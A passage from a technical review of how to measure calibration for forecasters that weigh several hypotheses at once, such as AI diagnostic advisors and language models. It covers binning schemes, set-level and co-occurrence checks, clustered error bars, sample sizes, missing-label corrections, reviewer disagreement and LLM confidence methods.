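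Equal-size bins can hide the errors completely. With ten bins of 1,000 patients each, nine contain only forecasts of 0.01. The tenth contains 500 more forecasts of 0.01 and all the forecasts of 0.60 and 0.90. Its average forecast and its observed frequency are both 0.395, so the ECE is zero if the clots among the patients with forecasts of 0.01 are evenly spread.

Henning and colleagues propose a binning scheme that gives high and low predictions equal weight. For each hypothesis, the evaluator does the following:

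1. Separate the predictions of 0.50 or more from those below 0.50.
2. Divide each group into five bins of roughly equal size.
3. Use fewer bins if necessary, so that each contains at least five predictions. If either group has fewer than ten predictions, use one bin for the high predictions and one for the low ones.
4. If no prediction reaches 0.50, divide them all into ten bins of roughly equal size.
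5. Average the gaps over the bins, without weighting them by size.

The final score is the average over all hypotheses:

ECE_ML = (1/C) Σ_c (1/M_c) Σₘ |o_cm − s_cm|,

where C is the number of hypotheses and M_c is the number of bins for hypothesis c. In the blood clot example, the five bins of low forecasts have no gap. Two of the five bins of high forecasts have a gap of 0.30 and three have a gap of 0.20. The average over all ten bins is 0.12, which is ten times the fixed-width result.

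Henning and colleagues compared bin sizes on the hospital notes, from a collection called MIMIC-III, and on news articles labelled with 103 topics, from a collection called RCV1:

| | MIMIC-III, fixed-width | MIMIC-III, new scheme | RCV1, fixed-width | RCV1, new scheme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bins with 10 predictions or fewer | 40.4% | 2.2% | 73.0% | 22.2% |
| Bins with 100 predictions or fewer | 43.9% | 2.5% | 82.1% | 42.2% |
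| Median bin size | 1,627 | 163 | 3 | 231 |

These figures exclude empty bins. If the cases were split equally among ten bins, each would hold about 163 of the 1,631 hospital notes or 231 of the 2,315 news articles. The median fixed-width bin held almost all of the hospital notes, but only three of the news articles. A bin of three can only have an observed frequency of 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%, so it provides little evidence about calibration.

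Henning and colleagues tried nine combinations of the number of bins and the minimum bin size, and the ranking of the models on the news articles stayed the same. But with equal weighting, a bin of five high predictions can count as much as a bin with hundreds of low ones. Even if an advisor's forecasts of 0.90 are perfectly calibrated, the gap in a bin of five will average 0.12 by chance. The score also no longer measures the error to expect in a randomly chosen prediction.

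The dividing line at 0.50 may not suit dangerous conditions either. In the earlier example, a blood clot was worth testing for at a probability of 0.05. Henning and colleagues allow evaluators to divide predictions at a threshold chosen for safety, as long as they use the same threshold for every model compared. Dividing at 0.05 would show separately how reliable the advisor is for patients it would send for a test and for patients it wouldn't.

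### Checking only the top of the list

Ullah and Zhang avoid the easy negatives by checking only the k hypotheses that a model ranks highest in each case. This fits an advisor that shows doctors a short list. Henning and colleagues object that the method pools the top predictions, so errors on different hypotheses can still cancel. Choosing k is also hard when the number of true hypotheses varies, as in the hospital notes, which had 16 codes on average with a standard deviation of 8.

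A top-k check can still find errors that a label-wise check misses. Ullah and Zhang give an example with two equally common kinds of case, which could be two kinds of patient:

| | Heart failure, stated | Heart failure, actual | Pneumonia, stated | Pneumonia, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First kind of patient | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Second kind of patient | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

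The forecasts for both conditions are calibrated. Heart failure always gets 0.70, and 70% of all patients have it. But if the advisor shows only its top diagnosis, the first kind of patient will see pneumonia at 0.90, which is correct, and the second will see heart failure at 0.70, when the actual chance is 0.60. Heart failure is the top diagnosis only for the patients in whom 0.70 is too high. A hospital that displays only top diagnoses should therefore check the calibration of those diagnoses as well as that of each condition.

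### The chance that at least one hypothesis is true

The set-level confidence is the probability that at least one hypothesis on the list is true. Puri and colleagues test this with a measure called set ECE. When several answers can be right, they calculate the set-level confidence from the individual confidences q, using the independence shortcut described earlier:

set-level confidence = 1 − ∏(1 − q).

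They then bin these values and compare them with how often the list contained at least one right answer. When only one answer can be right, they add the confidences, which is correct because the answers are mutually exclusive.

In the running example, this product formula gives 0.80 instead of the correct 0.70. An advisor that reported both marginals correctly would therefore look overconfident on patients like this one, with a set ECE of 0.10. If the conditions occurred together less often than independence implies, the same advisor would look underconfident.

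The measure can also give a perfect score to wrong probabilities. If the advisor reported 0.50 for heart failure and 0.40 for pneumonia, the formula would give 1 − 0.50 × 0.60 = 0.70, and the set ECE would be zero. But both marginals would be 0.10 too low, and the expected Brier total would rise from 0.490 to 0.510.

Puri and colleagues trained one model to list correct answers and another to also give calibrated confidences. The added training lowered set ECE from 0.13 to 0.02 on simulated diagnoses and from 0.44 to 0.26 on programming tasks. These figures combine errors in the individual confidences with any error from assuming independence, and the two can offset each other. On the programming tasks, one misunderstanding could make all three of a model's programs fail, so assuming independence probably overstates the chance that at least one works.

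A better check uses a probability the advisor reports directly. If the advisor gives "none of the listed conditions" a probability of 0.30, its set-level confidence that at least one is present is 0.70. The evaluator can check this like any other yes-or-no forecast, without assuming how the conditions are linked. If the advisor reports only marginals of 0.60 and 0.50, the evaluator can still check whether the observed frequency of at least one condition is between 0.60 and 1.00, the range those marginals imply.

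A stricter set-level check tests whether the advisor gives the right probability to the exact set of true hypotheses. For long lists of hypotheses, the product formula makes these probabilities too small to check. Henning and colleagues calculate that a model that gives the right answer a probability of 0.99 for each of the 8,930 hospital codes would give the correct set a probability of about 10⁻³⁹.

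### Comparing predicted and observed co-occurrence

An evaluator can test dependence by counting how often hypotheses are true together. Among 1,000 patients like the one in the running example, the advisor's probabilities imply that 400 have both conditions, while independence would imply 300. The standard error is about 15 patients, so the count would clearly distinguish the two. Even 100 patients would usually give some indication. The evaluator can also check the conditional probabilities by seeing whether pneumonia is present in about 67% of the patients with heart failure and 25% of those without heart failure.

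When patients have different probabilities, the evaluator should add up each patient's predicted probability of having both conditions and compare the total with the number who have both. Multiplying the overall frequencies of the two conditions would be misleading. Suppose half of the patients have a 0.90 chance of each condition, the other half have a 0.10 chance of each, and the conditions are independent within each half. Each condition then has an overall frequency of 0.50, so multiplying the frequencies predicts that 25% of patients have both. The actual figure is 41%, because the two conditions are concentrated in the same high-risk patients.

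Park and Read (2025), in *Estimating Conditional Covariance between labels for Multilabel Data*, explain that whether labels are independent can't be determined from the labels alone, because their probabilities depend on the details of each case. They compared three statistical models for estimating the link that remains after accounting for those details. All three could detect a link, but they also estimated that its strength varied between cases when it was constant.

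If an advisor reports only marginals, the evaluator can estimate the remaining link by subtracting each stated probability from its outcome, multiplying the two differences for each patient, and averaging the products across patients. A patient with both conditions contributes (1 − 0.60) × (1 − 0.50) = 0.20, while one with only heart failure contributes 0.40 × (−0.50) = −0.20. If the marginals are accurate, the average estimates the chance of having both conditions minus what that chance would be if the conditions were independent. In the running example, the expected average is 0.40 − 0.30 = 0.10.

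For a longer list, the evaluator can measure how much the number of true hypotheses varies between cases. In the running example, patients have an average of 1.10 conditions whether or not the conditions are linked. The variance in the number of conditions per patient is 0.69 with the link, but would be 0.49 if the conditions were independent. This check tests all the links at once, though positive and negative links can cancel.

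The strictest standard, canonical calibration, requires every combination of hypotheses to occur as often as the advisor's full joint distribution implies. *Copula Based Trainable Calibration Error Estimator of Multi-Label Classification with Label Interdependencies* (Panda and Garain, 2025) estimates canonical calibration error using a copula, a function that joins marginal probabilities into a joint distribution. Henning and colleagues point out that the test used only 20 labels, each with more than 100 examples, and that estimating copulas reliably for thousands of rare labels remains an open problem.

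### Counting cases instead of predictions

Calibration estimates need error bars. Several predictions about one patient provide less information than the same number about different patients, because if an advisor misjudges how ill a patient is, its forecasts for several conditions may all be wrong in the same direction.

*GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, gives a formula for how much correlated errors increase the variance of an average. If each case has n predictions whose errors have an average correlation of ρ, the variance of the overall average is 1 + ρ(n − 1) times what it would be if the predictions were independent. In the running example, the correlation between the two conditions is 0.41, so the variance is 1.41 times as large. With ten conditions and a correlation of 0.40, the factor would be 4.6, and the average of the 1,000 predictions for 100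 patients would be only about as precise as an average of 217 independent ones.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives a formula that accounts for these links without needing a single correlation. If s is the score for a prediction and s̄ is the average score,

clustered standard error = √[SE² + (1/n²) Σ (sᵢ − s̄)(sⱼ − s̄)],

where SE is the ordinary standard error, n is the total number of predictions and the sum covers all ordered pairs of different predictions within the same case. Miller applied it to tests in which groups of questions share a passage of text or are translations of each other. The correct standard error was 1.10 times the ordinary one on one test, 1.88 times on another and 3.05 times on a third.

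The error bars for ECE have no equally simple formula because ECE takes the absolute value of each gap. An evaluator can instead use the bootstrap, drawing new samples from the data at random, allowing repeats, and recalculating ECE each time. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing language models, draws whole groups of related observations. For an advisor, each group would be one patient's predictions and outcomes. Drawing predictions separately would break the links between conditions and usually make the error bars too narrow.

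The difference may be modest in practice. *What Proves You Wrong* (2026), a test of research ideas written by language models, used 1,200 comparisons in 200 groups. Resampling whole groups made the confidence intervals 11% to 27% wider, but the most common ranking of the models stayed the same.

These methods also need enough cases. *GYROval* cites about 50 groups as a standard minimum for clustered standard errors. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns that the usual confidence intervals can fail on small tests with grouped questions.

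Resampling doesn't remove the upward bias in ECE. One remedy is to simulate outcomes from the advisor's own probabilities and see what ECE it would get if it were perfectly calibrated. The simulation should use the full joint distribution if the advisor reports one, since simulating each condition independently would usually make chance differences look too small. *A Confidence Interval for the $\ell_2$ Expected Calibration Error* (2024) takes another approach, providing confidence intervals for a version of ECE based on squared gaps.

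### How many cases a rare hypothesis needs

When checking calibration for a rare condition, the number of patients who have it matters more than the total number of patients. Collins, Ogundimu and Altman (2015), in *Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model*, repeatedly drew samples of different sizes from a large medical dataset to test six prediction models. They recommend at least 100 patients who experience the predicted event, and ideally 200 or more. *External validation of clinical prediction models* cites advice to include at least 100 patients with the outcome and 100 without, and preferably more than 250 of each.

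The numbers of patients this requires are:

| Condition | Frequency | Patients for 100 with and 100 without | Patients for 250 with and 250 without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart failure | 0.60 | 250 | 625 |
| Pneumonia | 0.50 | 200 | 500 |
| Blood clot | 0.05 | 2,000 | 5,000 |
| Blood clot with heart failure | 0.02 | 5,000 | 12,500 |
| A one-in-a-thousand disease | 0.001 | 100,000 | 250,000 |

If 100 of 2,000 patients have a clot, the 95% confidence interval for the frequency of clots is about 4% to 6%. This is precise enough to detect that an advisor's average forecast is twice as high as it should be, but checking calibration within separate forecast bins would take more patients.

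Small samples can make even a perfectly calibrated model look miscalibrated. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)* illustrates this with a model that predicts which patients with covid-19 will get worse in hospital. It shows 100 calibration curves, each from a simulated sample of 100 patients with about 43 events. The curves vary widely even though the model's probabilities are exactly right in the simulation.

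When there are too few cases for bins, an evaluator can use simpler checks. *Calibration*, a guide to medical prediction models, describes four increasingly strict levels of calibration. The first compares the average forecast with the overall frequency. The second also estimates a calibration slope, which should be 1. A slope below 1 means the forecasts are too extreme, so high ones tend to be too high and low ones too low. A slope above 1 means they are too cautious. An evaluator can also pool rare conditions with similar frequencies, but then their errors can cancel again.

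### Why calibration needs a proper score beside it

A well-calibrated advisor may be unable to tell patients apart, as the earlier example from the Paris emergency department showed. In the bird study, AudioProtoPNet was the best at ranking recordings that contained a species above those that didn't, but its overall calibration was worse than Perch v2's. An evaluator looking only at calibration would have chosen Perch v2, which was slightly worse at recognising birds.

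Correcting calibration may also improve forecasts only slightly. For the legal document model, Ullah and Zhang fitted a rule that adjusts the probabilities without changing their order. ECE for the top five labels fell from 9.25 to 0.59 percentage points, but the Brier score fell only from 0.190 to 0.178. Most of the Brier penalty came from uncertainty about which labels applied, and the adjustment couldn't remove that uncertainty.

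A Brier score alone doesn't show whether an advisor's probabilities can be trusted, because good discrimination between cases can make up for poor calibration. Evaluators should report calibration and discrimination separately, along with the Brier score of an advisor that gives every patient the same probabilities, equal to the overall frequency of each cause. In the Paris study, that advisor's Brier scores, summed over the five listed causes, would average 0.87 per patient. An advisor that reads the patient's notes should have a lower total on the same patients.

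## Recording which hypotheses turned out to be true

Every score and calibration check needs an outcome for each hypothesis, but hospital files often leave some outcomes out. A doctor who treats a patient for both heart failure and pneumonia may enter only one as the main diagnosis. An evaluator who counts every other diagnosis as false will then mark correct forecasts as wrong.

### Files with room for one cause

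Suppose the doctor enters one main cause per patient and picks at random when both conditions are present. For 100 patients like the one in the running example, the file would look like this:

| What the patients have | Patients | Entered as heart failure | Entered as pneumonia | Entered as neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 40 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| Heart failure only | 20 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Pneumonia only | 10 | 0 | 10 | 0 |
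| Neither | 30 | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| Total | 100 | 40 | 30 | 30 |

Of 100 patients, 60 have heart failure, but the records show it for only 40. A calibrated forecast of 0.60 therefore looks 20 points overconfident, as does a calibrated forecast of 0.50 for pneumonia.

A model tuned to this file would learn to report 0.40 and 0.30, the probabilities that the doctor will enter each condition. With 0.30 for "neither", they add up to 1. The tuned model's expected Brier total is 0.45 when scored against the file, compared with 0.53 for the honest advisor. The totals are 0.57 and 0.49 when scored against what the patients actually have. A doctor who treats heart failure at a probability of 0.50 or more would treat this patient on the honest forecast but not on the tuned one. Only the forecast for "neither" is unaffected, so a single-cause file can still be used to check set-level confidence.

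In practice, the choice is unlikely to be random. If doctors always entered heart failure when both conditions were present, they would record heart failure for 60% of patients and pneumonia for 10%. The heart failure forecast would look perfect, and the pneumonia forecast would look 40 points too high. *Seeing Beyond the Obvious* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) similarly argues that when each photograph gets one label, people tend to label the most prominent object. In one large photo collection, a model's internal representations of handbags differed noticeably depending on whether the handbag was the most prominent object. Unrecorded cases may therefore differ from recorded ones. For example, a doctor might record only pneumonia for a patient who has severe pneumonia and mild heart failure.

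Many developers train on incompletely labelled data by treating every unrecorded label as false. *Adaptive Gradient Calibration for Single-Positive Multi-Label Learning* (2025) warns that this penalises a model for predicting labels that may be true.

### Correcting for missing labels

The usual correction starts from the chance that a true label gets recorded, which researchers call its propensity. Schultheis and Babbar (2021), in *Unbiased Loss Functions for Multilabel Classification with Missing Labels*, assume that annotators record a true label with probability r and never record a false one. It follows that

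P(recorded) = r × P(true).

For heart failure, r is 40/60 = 0.67. Dividing the recorded frequency of 0.40 by 0.67 gives back the true 0.60.

The same idea corrects a score. Let L₁ be the penalty for a forecast if the hypothesis is true and L₀ the penalty if it is false. The evaluator needs a penalty U₁ for recorded cases and U₀ for unrecorded ones that give the right average. A false hypothesis always goes unrecorded, so U₀ must equal L₀. A true one is recorded with probability r, so

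rU₁ + (1 − r)L₀ = L₁, which gives U₁ = [L₁ − (1 − r)L₀] / r.

For a heart failure forecast of 0.60, the Brier penalties are L₁ = 0.16 and L₀ = 0.36, so U₁ is (0.16 − 0.12) / 0.67 = 0.06. With heart failure on file for 40% of patients, the expected penalty is 0.40 × 0.06 + 0.60 × 0.36 = 0.24, the same as with complete outcomes. The tuned model's forecast of 0.40 gets 0.28, so the honest forecast again has the lower penalty. Corrected penalties for several hypotheses can be added together.

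The correction makes the score noisier, because each recorded case also stands in for unrecorded ones. For patients who all get the same forecast, the variance of the average penalty rises by a factor of

(1 − rp) / [r(1 − p)],

where p is the true probability. The factor for heart failure is 2.25, so 225 patients with single-cause files provide about as much precision as 100 with complete outcomes. For a blood clot with a probability of 0.05 that doctors record one time in five, the factor is 5.2. Schultheis and Babbar prove that the correction is essentially unique, so an evaluator who wants less variance has to accept some bias.

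The problem is worse for measures that depend on the whole set of true labels, such as recall, the fraction of true labels that a model finds. In a simulation with 100 labels, Schultheis and Babbar found that corrected recall became too noisy to use when r fell below about 0.4, and that uncorrected recall was then closer to the true recall.

Training on corrected penalties can also make a model worse. The corrected log penalty for a recorded case falls without limit as the forecast approaches 1, which rewards a model for claiming certainty about recorded cases. Schultheis and Babbar tested several corrected penalties on Amazon product data after deleting all but between 1/2 and 1/20 of the true labels. The log penalty on complete test labels was 0.041 for a model trained on complete data, 0.089 for one trained on the incomplete data, and 0.058 for one trained on the incomplete data with the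 correction. But with the squared hinge loss, another common training penalty, the correction reduced the share of top-ranked labels that were right from 82.4% to 73.2%.

### When nobody knows the recording chance

Calculating the recording chance of 0.67 required knowing that 60 patients had heart failure, which someone with only the file wouldn't know. A recorded frequency of 0.40 is consistent with a true probability of 0.60 and a recording chance of 0.67, but also with a true probability of 0.80 and a recording chance of 0.50. *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data under the Selected At Random Assumption* (2018) calls the problem "ill-defined" for this reason.

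Even if we know that the doctor picks at random, the true probability of heart failure could be anywhere from 0.40 to 0.70, because the file doesn't show how often the conditions occur together. Its totals would be 40, 30 and 30 whether no patients had both conditions or 60 did.

Extra assumptions can narrow the possibilities. *Double logistic regression approach to biased positive-unlabeled data* (2022) shows that if the true probability and the recording chance both follow a logistic model, the data determine the two functions but not which is which. An evaluator still couldn't tell whether the probability is 0.60 and the recording chance 0.67, or the reverse.

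The recording chance can also differ between patients. If the doctor picks at random, it equals 1 minus half the probability of pneumonia given heart failure. For a patient for whom that probability is only 0.10, the recording chance is 0.95. If the probability of heart failure is still 0.60, heart failure will be on file for 57% of such patients. Dividing by 0.67 would turn this into 86% and make a correct forecast of 60% look far too low. *PUe* (2026) uses a neural network to estimate a separate recording chance for each case, but such estimates still depend on assumptions that can't be confirmed from the file.

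Wrong estimates of the chance that a true label is recorded can produce absurd results. *On Missing Labels, Long-tails and Propensities in Extreme Multi-label Classification* (Schultheis, Wydmuch and colleagues, 2022) examines a widely used formula that estimates this chance from how common a label is. On one set of Amazon products, using the formula gave an estimate of 326% for the share of top-ranked labels that were right. Researchers usually rescale such figures to stay below 100%, which hides the error.

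Futami and Ishida's *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (2026) estimates calibration without needing each case's chance of being recorded. The method needs a representative sample of confirmed cases and the overall frequency of the condition. Suppose 40% of all patients have heart failure, an advisor gives half of all patients a 0.60 probability of having it, and 75% of the confirmed cases fall in that half. The frequency in that half is then 0.40 × 0.75 / 0.50 = 0.60, which matches the forecast. But if doctors mainly confirm obvious cases, the 75% will be too high and the advisor will look underconfident.

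The most reliable solution is to check some cases properly. Schultheis and colleagues recommend even a small test set that is complete, or whose gaps are random and known. They used a Yahoo dataset in which 5,400 users had each rated ten randomly chosen items out of 1,000. The accuracy of a model's top recommendation was 61% without correction, 66% with the usual formula, and 74% with recording chances estimated with the help of these ratings. A hospital could have reviewers check every hypothesis for a random sample of patients. If 100 of them had heart failure and the true recording chance was 0.67, the standard error of the estimate would be about 0.05.

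### What the labels in DDXPlus mean

A dataset can also have a complete list of hypotheses for every case without recording which were true. In DDXPlus, the collection of simulated patients described earlier, each patient has only one disease, and a commercial rule-based system generated the list from the patient's symptoms and medical history. Fansi Tchango and colleagues describe such a list as "plausible diseases the patient might be suffering from", so it shows which diseases are worth considering.

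One sample patient is a 79-year-old woman with chest pain and a collapsed lung. The list contains seven diseases, and the one she has comes last:

| Disease | Does she have it? | On the list? | Score on the list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unstable angina | No | Yes | 0.262 |
| Stable angina | No | Yes | 0.201 |
| Heart attack | No | Yes | 0.160 |
| Acid reflux | No | Yes | 0.145 |
| Inflammation around the heart | No | Yes | 0.091 |
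| Atrial fibrillation | No | Yes | 0.082 |
| Collapsed lung | Yes | Yes | 0.060 |

What a probability means depends on which column the evaluator scores it against. If the evaluator uses the first column, it is the chance that the simulated patient has the disease, and the probabilities for all diseases should add up to 1. If the evaluator uses the second, as Puri and colleagues do, it is the chance that the rule-based system would list the disease. A perfect forecaster of the list would give all seven listed diseases a probability of 1, although the patient has only one of them. If the evaluator uses the third, the model learns to copy the system's scores.

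These scores are a poor substitute for probabilities of disease. The true disease ranked first for just over 70% of patients. Fansi Tchango and colleagues discarded any patient whose true disease was missing from the list, so we can't tell from the dataset how often such a system misses the real cause. To balance the data, they raised the rates of rare diseases to at least 10% and capped common ones at 100%, so even the first column doesn't reflect how common the diseases are in real patients.

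None of the columns in DDXPlus can be used to test forecasts of diseases that occur together, because each record has only one disease. To get patients with several conditions, Kesmen and colleagues had to merge records and ask a language model how often the diseases co-occur.

### When reviewers disagree

Even reviewers who consider every hypothesis may reach different verdicts, and evaluators often record only the majority verdict. Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022), in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*, argue that this makes measured calibration misleading. If 60% of reviewers say yes in every case of a certain kind, the majority verdict is always yes, so a forecast of 0.60 will look 40 points underconfident even though it matches the reviewers exactly.

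Baan and colleagues demonstrated this with pairs of sentences. For each pair, 100 people had judged whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. They compared a language model, RoBERTa, with an "oracle" whose probability for each answer was that answer's share of the votes. The oracle's top answer always matched the majority's, but its average confidence was only 0.75, so its ECE was 0.25. RoBERTa's ECE was 0.14, although its top answer matched the majority's only 74% of the time. A standard adjustment to RoBERTa's probabilities cut its ECE to 0.03, but their average distance from the vote shares fell only from 0.26 to 0.22.

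This argument is strongest when the answer is a matter of judgment, such as whether heart failure "contributed" to a patient's breathlessness. Whether a blood clot is present is a matter of fact, and reviewers' votes are only evidence about it. If 60% of reviewers see a clot on a scan, the probability of a clot could be well above or below 0.60, depending on how reliable they are, and a better scan would be more useful than more votes.

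Comparing a forecast with the vote share for a single case takes many reviewers, as Baan and colleagues acknowledge. If the share among all doctors were 0.60, the share among three would differ from it by 0.23 on average. Checking calibration over many cases is easier. Instead of taking a majority vote, the evaluator can count each reviewer's verdict separately, with a weight of one third if there are three. The average over those cases will then match the share among all doctors.

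When several hypotheses can be true at once, taking a majority vote on each one can also produce a combination that most reviewers reject. Suppose one reviewer finds both heart failure and pneumonia, a second finds only heart failure, and a third finds only pneumonia. Each condition gets two of the three votes, so the file will show both, although only one reviewer found both.

### Rules for an outcome record

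A hospital that wants to check an AI advisor should create a separate outcome record instead of relying on the main diagnosis. For one patient, it might look like this:

| Hypothesis | Criterion, fixed beforehand | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Heart failure | Present on arrival, judged from the full chart and a heart scan | True |
| Pneumonia | Present on arrival, judged from the full chart and a chest scan | False |
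| Blood clot in the lung | Visible on a scan within 48 hours | Unknown, no scan |
| None of the listed conditions | All of the above are false | False |

1. Give a verdict for every hypothesis the advisor was asked about, including "none of these". If a narrow hypothesis such as bacterial pneumonia is true, mark the broader one as true as well.
2. Keep "unknown" apart from "false", and note why the answer is unknown.
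3. Follow up a random sample of the unknown cases.
4. Store each reviewer's full set of verdicts, even if the hospital also needs a single final answer.
5. Write down the criteria before anyone sees the outcomes, and don't show reviewers the advisor's probabilities.

The second and third rules matter most for conditions that doctors test for selectively. Suppose the advisor correctly gives 1,000 patients a 0.05 chance of a clot. Doctors scan the 200 who look most ill and find 20 clots, while another 30 go undetected among the rest. Counting the unscanned patients as clot-free gives a frequency of 2%, and leaving them out gives 10%. If the hospital also scans a random 160 of the other 800 and finds 6 clots, each of those 6 counts as five, because one in five of that group was scanned. The estimate is then 20 + 30 = 50 clots, or 5%.

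The criteria need to specify whether a condition must be present or must be causing the symptoms, which tests count, and by when the condition must be confirmed. Otherwise, a reviewer who has seen a forecast of 0.90 may be more willing to call a borderline scan positive. The choice of which diagnosis to record can matter just as much. Emergency and discharge diagnoses of pneumonia often disagreed in the Hannover study, so an advisor calibrated against one could look badly overconfident when scored against the other.

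## How language models express confidence when several answers are right

We can test any probability that an advisor reports against a record of outcomes. There are several ways to get a probability from a language model, and they can give very different numbers for the same answer. Some measure the answer's marginal probability, which is the chance that it is right whether or not other answers are too, while others measure its share of a fixed total, and that share shrinks when another answer is also right.

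A language model writes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step it calculates a probability for every token it could write next, and these probabilities add up to 1. Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, list six common approaches to estimating a model's confidence. Two of them train an additional model or classifier to predict whether an answer is right. The other four need no training:

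| Method | How it works | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | Combine the probabilities the model gave to the tokens in its answer | A share, since all possible answers divide a total of 1 |
| Agreement | Ask the same question many times and count how often an answer recurs | A share of the samples |
| Verbalised confidence | Ask the model to write down a probability | A marginal if the question is about one hypothesis, but possibly a share if the model rates several together |
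| Self-judgement | Show the model an answer, ask whether it is true, and take the probability of the word "true" | A marginal, since "true" competes only with "false" |

Suppose someone asks a model to name an over-the-counter headache drug. If it answers "ibuprofen" with probability 0.60, at most 0.40 is left for "acetaminophen", even if the model has ample evidence that both are right. If the user instead asks whether each drug is an acceptable answer, the model can give both a probability near 1. Researchers often average token probabilities over the length of an answer so that long answers don't score low just because they are long. The resulting scores no longer add up to 1, but they still tend to be lower when the probability is split among several right answers.

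### Agreement falls when right answers differ

Wang and colleagues illustrate the problem with 20 sampled answers to each of two questions. The first is about the active ingredient in Tylenol, and 18 answers are "acetaminophen", so confidence measured by agreement is 0.90. The second is a request for any over-the-counter headache drug. Again 18 answers are right, but 6 are "acetaminophen" and 12 are "ibuprofen", so confidence is only 0.30 for acetaminophen and 0.60 for ibuprofen.

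Wang and colleagues built MACE, their set of 12,000 questions, to measure this effect. It covers six subjects, including prizes, political offices and rivers, with equal numbers of questions that have one, two, four and six right answers. Every question asks for one answer, even when several are right. The researchers added right answers by widening a question's conditions without otherwise changing it, for example by asking who won a prize over five years instead of one. Experts checked the underlying facts for errors and missing answers.

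Wang and colleagues tested 15 methods on models released in 2024. These are some of the results for LLaMA-3.1-70B, in percent:

| | One right answer | Two | Four | Six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 48.0 | 55.4 | 59.9 | 61.7 |
| Agreement | 51.3 | 48.9 | 40.2 | 35.9 |
| Token probability, averaged over length | 77.6 | 76.4 | 73.0 | 71.0 |
| Verbalised, for a single answer | 94.8 | 94.7 | 93.1 | 92.3 |
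| Verbalised, for a list of candidates | 81.9 | 73.9 | 62.1 | 56.9 |
| Self-judgement | 79.2 | 79.0 | 76.8 | 75.4 |
| Self-judgement, with other candidates shown | 88.1 | 87.8 | 87.1 | 87.8 |

As the number of right answers rose from one to six, the questions became easier, but average agreement went from 3 points above accuracy to 26 points below it. Self-judgement changed much less, as expected of a marginal probability, but was too high throughout. Verbalised confidence in a single answer was also stable, but at least 30 points too high.

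The verbalised confidences for a list of candidates matter most for an advisor that lists explanations, and they fell by 25 points, even more than agreement did. This suggests that the model tended to split a total among the candidates when it listed them together, although each could be right.

Token probabilities fall for a similar reason to agreement. Martin Perl and Frederick Reines shared the 1995 Nobel Prize in Physics, so a model asked to name one winner can start with "Martin" or "Frederick". Wang and colleagues measured the entropy of LLaMA-3.1-70B's first-token probabilities, which is higher when the probability is more spread out. It rose from 1.22 with one right answer to 1.68 with six.

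The problem can be worse for models that can produce more of the right answers. Agreement fell by 15.4 points for the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA model but only 5.6 points for the 8-billion-parameter version, and Wang and colleagues found that larger models spread their answers over more of the possibilities. Newer models may therefore have the same problem, since agreement must fall whenever a model alternates between right answers.

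### What a sum over sampled answers means

Wang and colleagues propose a remedy, Semantic Confidence Aggregation, which samples 20 answers and adds up the probabilities the model gave them. The original version groups answers with the same meaning and drops groups with a low total, but adding all the probabilities worked about as well.

They judged the result by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would score 50%. On questions with one right answer, the sum scored 80.5%, about the same as agreement at 80.2%. On a mixture of all four question types, the sum scored 76.7% and agreement scored 75.3%. The sum therefore ranks answers slightly better, but AUROC doesn't test whether a confidence score is a valid probability.

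This sum counts an answer every time it is sampled and can exceed 1, so it is not a probability. The table below applies it to three questions. For each question, two wrong answers have a probability of 0.05 each, the 20 samples match the model's probabilities exactly, and each answer always has the same wording.

| Question | Main answers | Chance that a sampled answer is right | Highest agreement | Sum |
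|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active ingredient in Tylenol | Right 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 16.3 |
| Any headache drug | Right 0.60, right 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 9.1 |
| A question with one right answer | Right 0.60, wrong 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 9.1 |

For the headache question, the sum is 12 × 0.60 + 6 × 0.30 + 2 × 0.05 = 9.1. It would be the same if the second most common answer were wrong, so the method can't distinguish a choice between two right answers from real uncertainty. Dividing by 20 gives 0.455, the chance that two sampled answers are the same, so the sum measures how concentrated the answers are.

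Rescaling doesn't solve this. Wang and colleagues divided each group's total by the total for all groups, but without a cutoff the groups added up to 1 for every question, so the AUROC was exactly 50%. Counting each different answer once would also give a sum of 1 for all three questions in the table. Even a better sum would describe the question as a whole, while a doctor needs a separate probability for each condition.

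### Separate confidences that add up to too much

Asking about one answer at a time means that right answers don't have to share 100% between them, but it often makes the model overconfident instead. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, tested six open-weight models on multiple-choice questions with four options. They asked for the model's confidence in each option separately. Only one option was right, so the four numbers should have added up to 100%.

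The researchers presented each option in two ways, as the model's own earlier answer and as part of the user's message. They also compared three measures of confidence, using self-judgement, a stated percentage, and a choice of phrases from "very low" to "very high". Depending on the method, total confidence across the options averaged about 198% to 315% when they were presented as the model's own answers and 135% to 243% when they were presented as the user's.

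Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues presented each of the four options in turn as the model's own answer, whether or not the model had chosen it. This label alone raised the model's confidence in an option by an average of 16 percentage points for self-judgement, 18 for stated percentages and 27 for phrases. For GPT-5.2, the increases were 8, 11 and 22 points. The researchers therefore recommend presenting an answer as the user's when asking a model how confident it is in that answer. This reduces the error but doesn't eliminate it, as the totals show.

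Much of the problem seems to come from the training that turns a base model, which only continues text, into a chat assistant. When Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues used the token probabilities of the four options directly, the assistants' expected calibration error (ECE) averaged 15.8 points higher than the base models'. The training accounted for 13.1 of those points, and the chat format for the rest.

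The probabilities of overlapping hypotheses can correctly add up to more than 100%, so their total can't reveal such an error. When only one option can be right, some tests remove the excess by rescaling. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) asked 11 models for the probability of every option in multiple-choice questions, and divided each probability by the total if the total wasn't 100%. Across all the study's tests, the models were 88% confident in their favoured answer on average and were right 79% of the time.

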